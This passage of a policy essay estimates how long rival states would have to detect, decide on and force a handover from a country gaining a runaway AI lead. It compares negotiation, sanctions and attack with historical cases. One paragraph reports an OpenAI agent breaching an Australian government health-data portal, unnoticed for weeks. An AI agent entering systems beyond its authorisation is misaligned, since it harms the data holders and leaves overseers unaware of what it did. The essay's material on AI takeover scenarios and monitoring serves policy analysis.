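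Fearon's argument is more convincing than the opposing one as long as the rival has time to adapt. Decoys, hidden launchers and disconnected networks take people months or years to build. If the leader went through decades of technological change in one year, a rival working at ordinary speed might not finish them in time. His argument is therefore strongest when the lead grows gradually and for states that secure their forces beforehand. The many countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, Germany and Brazil, have no such protection of their own and would need an ally's deterrent to cover them. Even a rival with secure nuclear forces might be unable to make the leader share anything.

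### A range for the time available

Ways of pressuring the leader would probably fail one at a time. The leader's AI might secure its computer networks fairly soon, but replacing foreign chip suppliers would take longer, and neutralising a nuclear arsenal would take longer still. The table gives rough judgments of how long each kind of pressure could keep working, starting when outsiders can first see a dangerous lead.

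| Pace of AI progress | Sabotage through computer networks | Cutting off chips | Nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doublings, as in 2024–26 | Years | 3 to 5 years | Indefinitely, if rivals maintain their forces |
| Research that feeds on itself for about a year | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 3 years | Years, perhaps indefinitely |
| Superintelligence within days | Days or weeks | Too slow to matter | Unknown |

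The measurements from 2026 fit the first row best, but the companies' plans to automate research make the second row a serious possibility within a few years. The third row requires a jump in capability, and there is no sign of one yet. Even after such a jump, the leader would need some time to turn its new system into usable power.

In the second case, a reasonable estimate is that other states could still hope to coerce the leader for six months to two years. The lower figure assumes that they notice when the leader is about twice as capable as its nearest rival, which the formula puts six months before runaway growth. The upper figure includes as much as another year and a half for the leader to build weapons, defences and factories. If other states noticed only when the leader was three times as capable, they would have three months less. With steady progress they could have five years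 or more, and in a fast takeoff perhaps only days.

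## Adding up the time needed

If AI begins to speed up its own development, other states would have six months to two years to act. They could spend most of that time noticing the lead and deciding what to do about it, and they would still have to apply pressure, see the handover through and check the result.

### What rivals can see

Data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to watch. Satellites can photograph them during construction, and their power lines and cooling equipment indicate roughly how many chips they hold. Legal chip purchases leave traces in company accounts and customs records. Rivals can test any model that the leader sells or publishes, and their spies may steal plans, test results or weights.

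A system that a company uses only inside its laboratory is much harder to see. The building looks the same from above whether its chips are answering customers' questions or doing AI research. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that advances inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible" for an adversary to see from outside. Military science used to need so many people and so much money that rivals could often tell something was going on. AI that did the research itself would remove some of those signs.

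AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) applies this difficulty to MAIM. The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can tell when to carry it out, and the article gives four reasons why they might fail:

- **The usual measures can mislead.** Chips and data centres are only part of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and none of them shows up in a satellite photograph.
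- **Progress may come in jumps.** A laboratory could make a breakthrough and put it to use before foreign analysts had a clear picture of it.
- **The work is spread out.** At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites, and there are more in allied countries.
- **Spying makes the race worse.** An agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal some of it too. The rival will therefore tighten its secrecy, and it may spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

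The article's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 because it had cost so little to develop. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek had published R1's base model and a figure for its training cost less than a month earlier, so American officials seem to have missed public information. R1 also came from a follower that was catching up, whereas a country with a dominant lead would probably be using far more compute, which would give analysts more to notice. Still, the surprise suggests that governments can be slow to understand evidence they already have.

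AI Frontiers objects that the AI inspection tools Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for don't exist yet and might arrive only after a rival has passed the critical point. It also predicts that monitoring will be easier for China than for the United States, because security at American laboratories is poor and Chinese companies work closely with their government. However, Chinese companies publish many of their models, which American analysts can then study in detail.

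### The Australian portal

One incident from 2026 gives a rough measure of how long a government can take to learn of an AI incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data. The agent reportedly entered the portal on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September. The full delay was 84 days, with six to eleven weeks passing before OpenAI knew and up to six more before the government did.

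Early in that period, a spy in OpenAI's management or a law on reporting incidents would not have helped, because the company did not know what its agent had done. A government that relies on a developer to report trouble cannot learn of it before the developer does.

Detecting a dominant lead is a different task, however. The intrusion was a single event that may have left only a few traces in computer logs, whereas a lead would involve large numbers of chips and staff for months, and foreign intelligence services would be looking for it. But a government would also be trying to hide it, which makes their job harder than Australia's in that respect. Three months is therefore a guess at how long detection would take, which the Australian case makes reasonable but doesn't confirm.

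### Kreps's case for a faster race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty about rivals is a reason to move faster. In her volume with colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do or would tolerate. She builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another because the other can't tell defence from attack. Her example is the early nuclear age, between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

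Kreps believes a quick and visible race would shorten this period. She also expects AGI to help by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Governments and companies could run these simulations on their own systems but agree on common assumptions and formats, so that both sides in a crisis would have similar forecasts.

Her argument depends on the assumption that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and the amount of compute in use, even if companies keep their designs secret. She concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival does not. A leader close to dominance would have the most to gain from secrecy, so other states may be unable to observe its progress just when they need to.

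A faster race, by itself, leaves other states less time to act. Suppose a slow, secretive race gives them 24 months but hides the lead for the first 12, while a fast, open race gives them 9 months and hides the lead for only one. They would have 12 months to act in the slow race and 8 in the fast one. If the slow race also hid the lead for only one month, they would have 23. Openness adds time in this example, and Kreps gives no strong reason why it should require speed.

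Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed itself is dangerous because companies under pressure cut corners on safety. He says they now often allow days or weeks for outside testing, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Faster release helps detection slightly because outsiders see each model sooner, but it also means that nobody has tested the models properly. The benefit lasts only as long as companies keep releasing their best models.

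### Reaching a joint decision

A government that has noticed another country's lead in AI still has to decide what to demand, and unless it is very powerful, it needs partners. This has taken states anywhere from days to years. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions within four days and authorised the use of force after nearly four months. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Council did not order Iran to stop enriching uranium until July 2006.

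Governments could argue for years about an AI lead, as they could about Iran's intentions, whereas the invasion of Kuwait was impossible to deny. Potential partners would have to share secret intelligence to convince each other, and they might want different things. A middle power could be content with lasting access to the system, while China might want a copy of the weights and others might want every copy destroyed. The leader could offer some of them what they wanted, leaving the rest without those partners.

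MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) is more hopeful, because rivals have often joined forces against a common threat. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, promised Moscow help the same day. Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement three weeks later.

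Britain had already been at war with Germany for almost two years, though, so Churchill already knew that Germany was dangerous. MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat from AI is less clear and expects it to become clearer with time. MIRI also has in mind a superintelligence that nobody controls, which would threaten the United States and China alike. A dominant system under American control would threaten China and possibly the middle powers, but many middle powers rely on American protection and would find it hard to treat the United States as the enemy.

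Countries have also begun to form rival groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial from Hong Kong, describes Pax Silica, an American-led group of 26 signatories meant to secure AI supply chains. In July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members. Japan and South Korea, which could withhold materials and memory chips from the United States, belong to the American group. Members of the Chinese group have more reason to demand a share but fewer things that an American developer needs. The division is far from complete, since Pax Silica is not binding and Kazakhstan has joined both groups.

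### What the US–China channel has done so far

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, which gives some idea of how fast the two governments work together when they are on fairly good terms. They had agreed to start talks on AI four months earlier, at a May summit in Beijing, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

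Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and they would probably also need technical staff to run the channel. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, The Straits Times reported.

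The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced more promises. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication about the safety risks of AI. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December.

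There is no public sign that either government has used the channel. Two months is not long to set up something of this kind. The Board of Trade, a joint body on tariffs for uncontroversial goods, took about six months to hold its first meeting, a video conference, even though both sides expected to gain. The two countries agreed on the Board after the May summit, and it first met on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

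Even a working channel would do little to reveal a lead, because it is meant for reporting accidents and attacks. A company whose model had become much better at AI research would have neither to report. The channel could help later, when the two governments needed a quick way to make demands or explain a suspicious event.

### Three routes compared

Suppose other states demand that the leader stop large training runs, hand over a copy of its best model's weights and open its data centres to inspectors. They could try to get this by negotiation, trade pressure or attack. The table estimates how many months each step would take. The lower figure assumes that the step goes about as fast as in the quickest relevant case. The higher figure assumes a more ordinary pace, and the step could take longer than that.

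| Step | Negotiation | Trade pressure | Attack | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | Guesses |
| Decision | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | Lower figure a guess, higher one from the vote to use force over Kuwait |
| Pressure | 9 to 20 | 1 to 53 | 1 to 3 | Libya and Iran; Suez and the average successful sanctions; Syria and Serbia |
| Handover | 1.5 to 6 | 1.5 to 6 | 1.5 to 6 | Libya's nuclear parts and Iran |
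| Checking | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | Guesses |
| Total | 13.5 to 39 | 5.5 to 72 | 5.5 to 22 | |

The lower figure for attack assumes that the threat alone is enough, because Syria gave in to a threat of air strikes. Serbia, however, withdrew its forces from Kosovo in 1999 after NATO had bombed it for eleven weeks.

If the time available is 3 months, all three routes fail. Even if the leader gave in at once, the steps other than pressure would take 4.5 months at the faster pace, so the leader would be out of reach before the handover was complete and checked.

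If the deadline is 12 months away, trade pressure and attack succeed only if nearly every step goes about as fast as it can. At the ordinary pace, the steps other than pressure take 19 months, which is again too long whatever the leader decides. Even at its fastest, negotiation misses the deadline, but only by six weeks.

Thirty-six months is enough time for an attack at either pace. Negotiation at the ordinary pace takes three months too long. There is enough time for trade pressure if the leader gives in within about 17 months, but targets of successful sanctions have taken much longer on average.

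Attack looks best in this comparison mainly because the table assumes success and takes its figures from targets that could do little harm in return. If the leader never gives in, there is no handover and so no total time to list. The table can rule out routes that are too slow, but a fast enough route may still be very unlikely to work.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a useful check because both sides had nuclear weapons. The first Soviet missiles reached the island in mid-September, and an American aircraft photographed them on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade eight days later. The Soviet Union agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, and the United States lifted the blockade on 20 November. The time from the missiles' arrival to the end of the blockade was just over two months, shorter than anything in the table.

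Several things made the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba fast. Kennedy could decide without waiting for a coalition, and the photographs made the missiles' presence hard to dispute. He also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union gave up a few dozen missiles, which American crews could count on the decks of departing ships, and kept the rest of its arsenal. American officials learned only decades later that the Soviet Union had also sent dozens of short-range nuclear warheads to Cuba, which the count had missed.

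### Ways to save time

Some steps can overlap. Inspectors can check data centres while engineers are still handing over the system, and governments can start assembling a coalition before their intelligence services are certain. Preparation can also shorten the steps. States could agree in advance which projects would be unacceptable and what penalties would follow. They could also train the inspectors and require AI companies to report signs that their research was speeding up sharply.

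The next table applies these changes to the ordinary pace. It assumes that preparation cuts detection to 1 month, decision to 2 weeks and checking to 2 months, all guesses. It also assumes that the handover falls to 4 months, close to the 120 days the MIRI draft agreement allows for declaring and gathering chips.

| Change | Negotiation | Trade pressure | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 months | 72 months | 22 months |
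| Checking takes place during the handover | 33 months | 66 months | 16 months |
| Red lines and inspections prepared in advance | 27.5 months | 60.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Both changes | 25.5 months | 58.5 months | 8.5 months |

With both changes, negotiation fits comfortably into 36 months and attack into 12. Preparation saves much less time with trade pressure, since most of that time is spent waiting for the leader to give in. It would help most where the pressure itself is quick, as with a believable threat or an attack. The estimates for attack are the least reliable in the table because a country under bombardment might shut inspectors out altogether.

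Preparation has to begin before anyone can see a dangerous lead, when governments have the least reason to spend money and political effort on it. The incident channel is an early test, because if Washington and Beijing cannot agree on what counts as a serious accident, they are unlikely to have red lines ready for a dangerous lead.

### A freeze first

A freeze changes the calculation more than any other measure, because the parties then have to complete only the freeze before the original deadline.

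No freeze would be perfect, because the leader could keep improving its methods on small computers and use its existing models to design weapons. Suppose the time available was originally 12 months and a freeze slows the leader to a quarter of its former pace. If the freeze begins after 4 months, the remaining 8 months become 32, for a total of 36. If it begins after 11 months, the last month becomes 4, for a total of only 15.

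An early freeze would therefore leave enough time to negotiate at a fairly ordinary pace. To get a freeze within 4 months, other states would need to detect the lead and decide on a demand in 2 months. They would then have a month to apply pressure, about as long as the rare-earth dispute of 2025 lasted, and another month to check that the known data centres had stopped training. However, North Korea took 19 months to accept a freeze.

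Pressure that slows the leader has a similar effect and doesn't require the leader's consent. If sabotage sets the leader back by 6 months, a 12-month period becomes 18 months, which is long enough for the attack route at the ordinary pace, provided that checking takes place during the handover. A chip embargo would add little to a period that short because existing chips would keep running, but it could add more to a period of 3 years.

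The leader may also speed up once it knows other states have noticed. If they make their demand 7 months into the original 12 and the leader responds by working 50% faster, the remaining 5 months shrink to a little over 3. A demand without a freeze or some way to slow the leader could therefore leave other states with less time than if they had prepared quietly.

### The cost of a false alarm

The other way to save time is to act before the evidence is good. In an example from AI Frontiers, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. American sabotage would then start a needless conflict. The opposite mistake is to miss a new kind of model and let the other side become dominant.

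A simple calculation shows the trade-off between acting on a false alarm and waiting too long. Suppose a rival's AI programme looks suspicious on 100 occasions, and the rival is close to a dangerous lead on 10 of them. After one month, the evidence suggests danger in 70% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. This gives 7 correct alarms and 27 false ones, so an alarm is right about 21% of the time. By the sixth month, better intelligence suggests danger in 90% of the dangerous cases and only 5% of the harmless ones. An alarm is then right about 67% of the time, but any response starts five months later.

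Acting on the early alarm is justified only if the harm prevented when it is right is almost four times the harm done when it is wrong. For the later alarm, the harm prevented has to be only half the harm done. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but with any similar figures it is better to start with steps that do little damage if the alarm is false. A request for inspection or a short halt to training would lose the leader some secrecy and a few weeks, while a mistaken missile strike could start a war between nuclear powers.

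A frightened government may be less patient. In the small model of preventive war, a lagging state that expects only small losses attacks above a threshold of about 19%, so the early alarm, at 21%, would be enough to make it attack. AI Frontiers describes how this could spiral, with each side preparing to strike because it expects the other to.

Pruet and colleagues argue that a government is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. That belief could come from secure nuclear forces, good intelligence or inspectors already inside the leader's data centres. A mistaken attack would destroy that belief on both sides. The country attacked would also hide its next project more carefully, so its rivals would need longer to detect a real lead.
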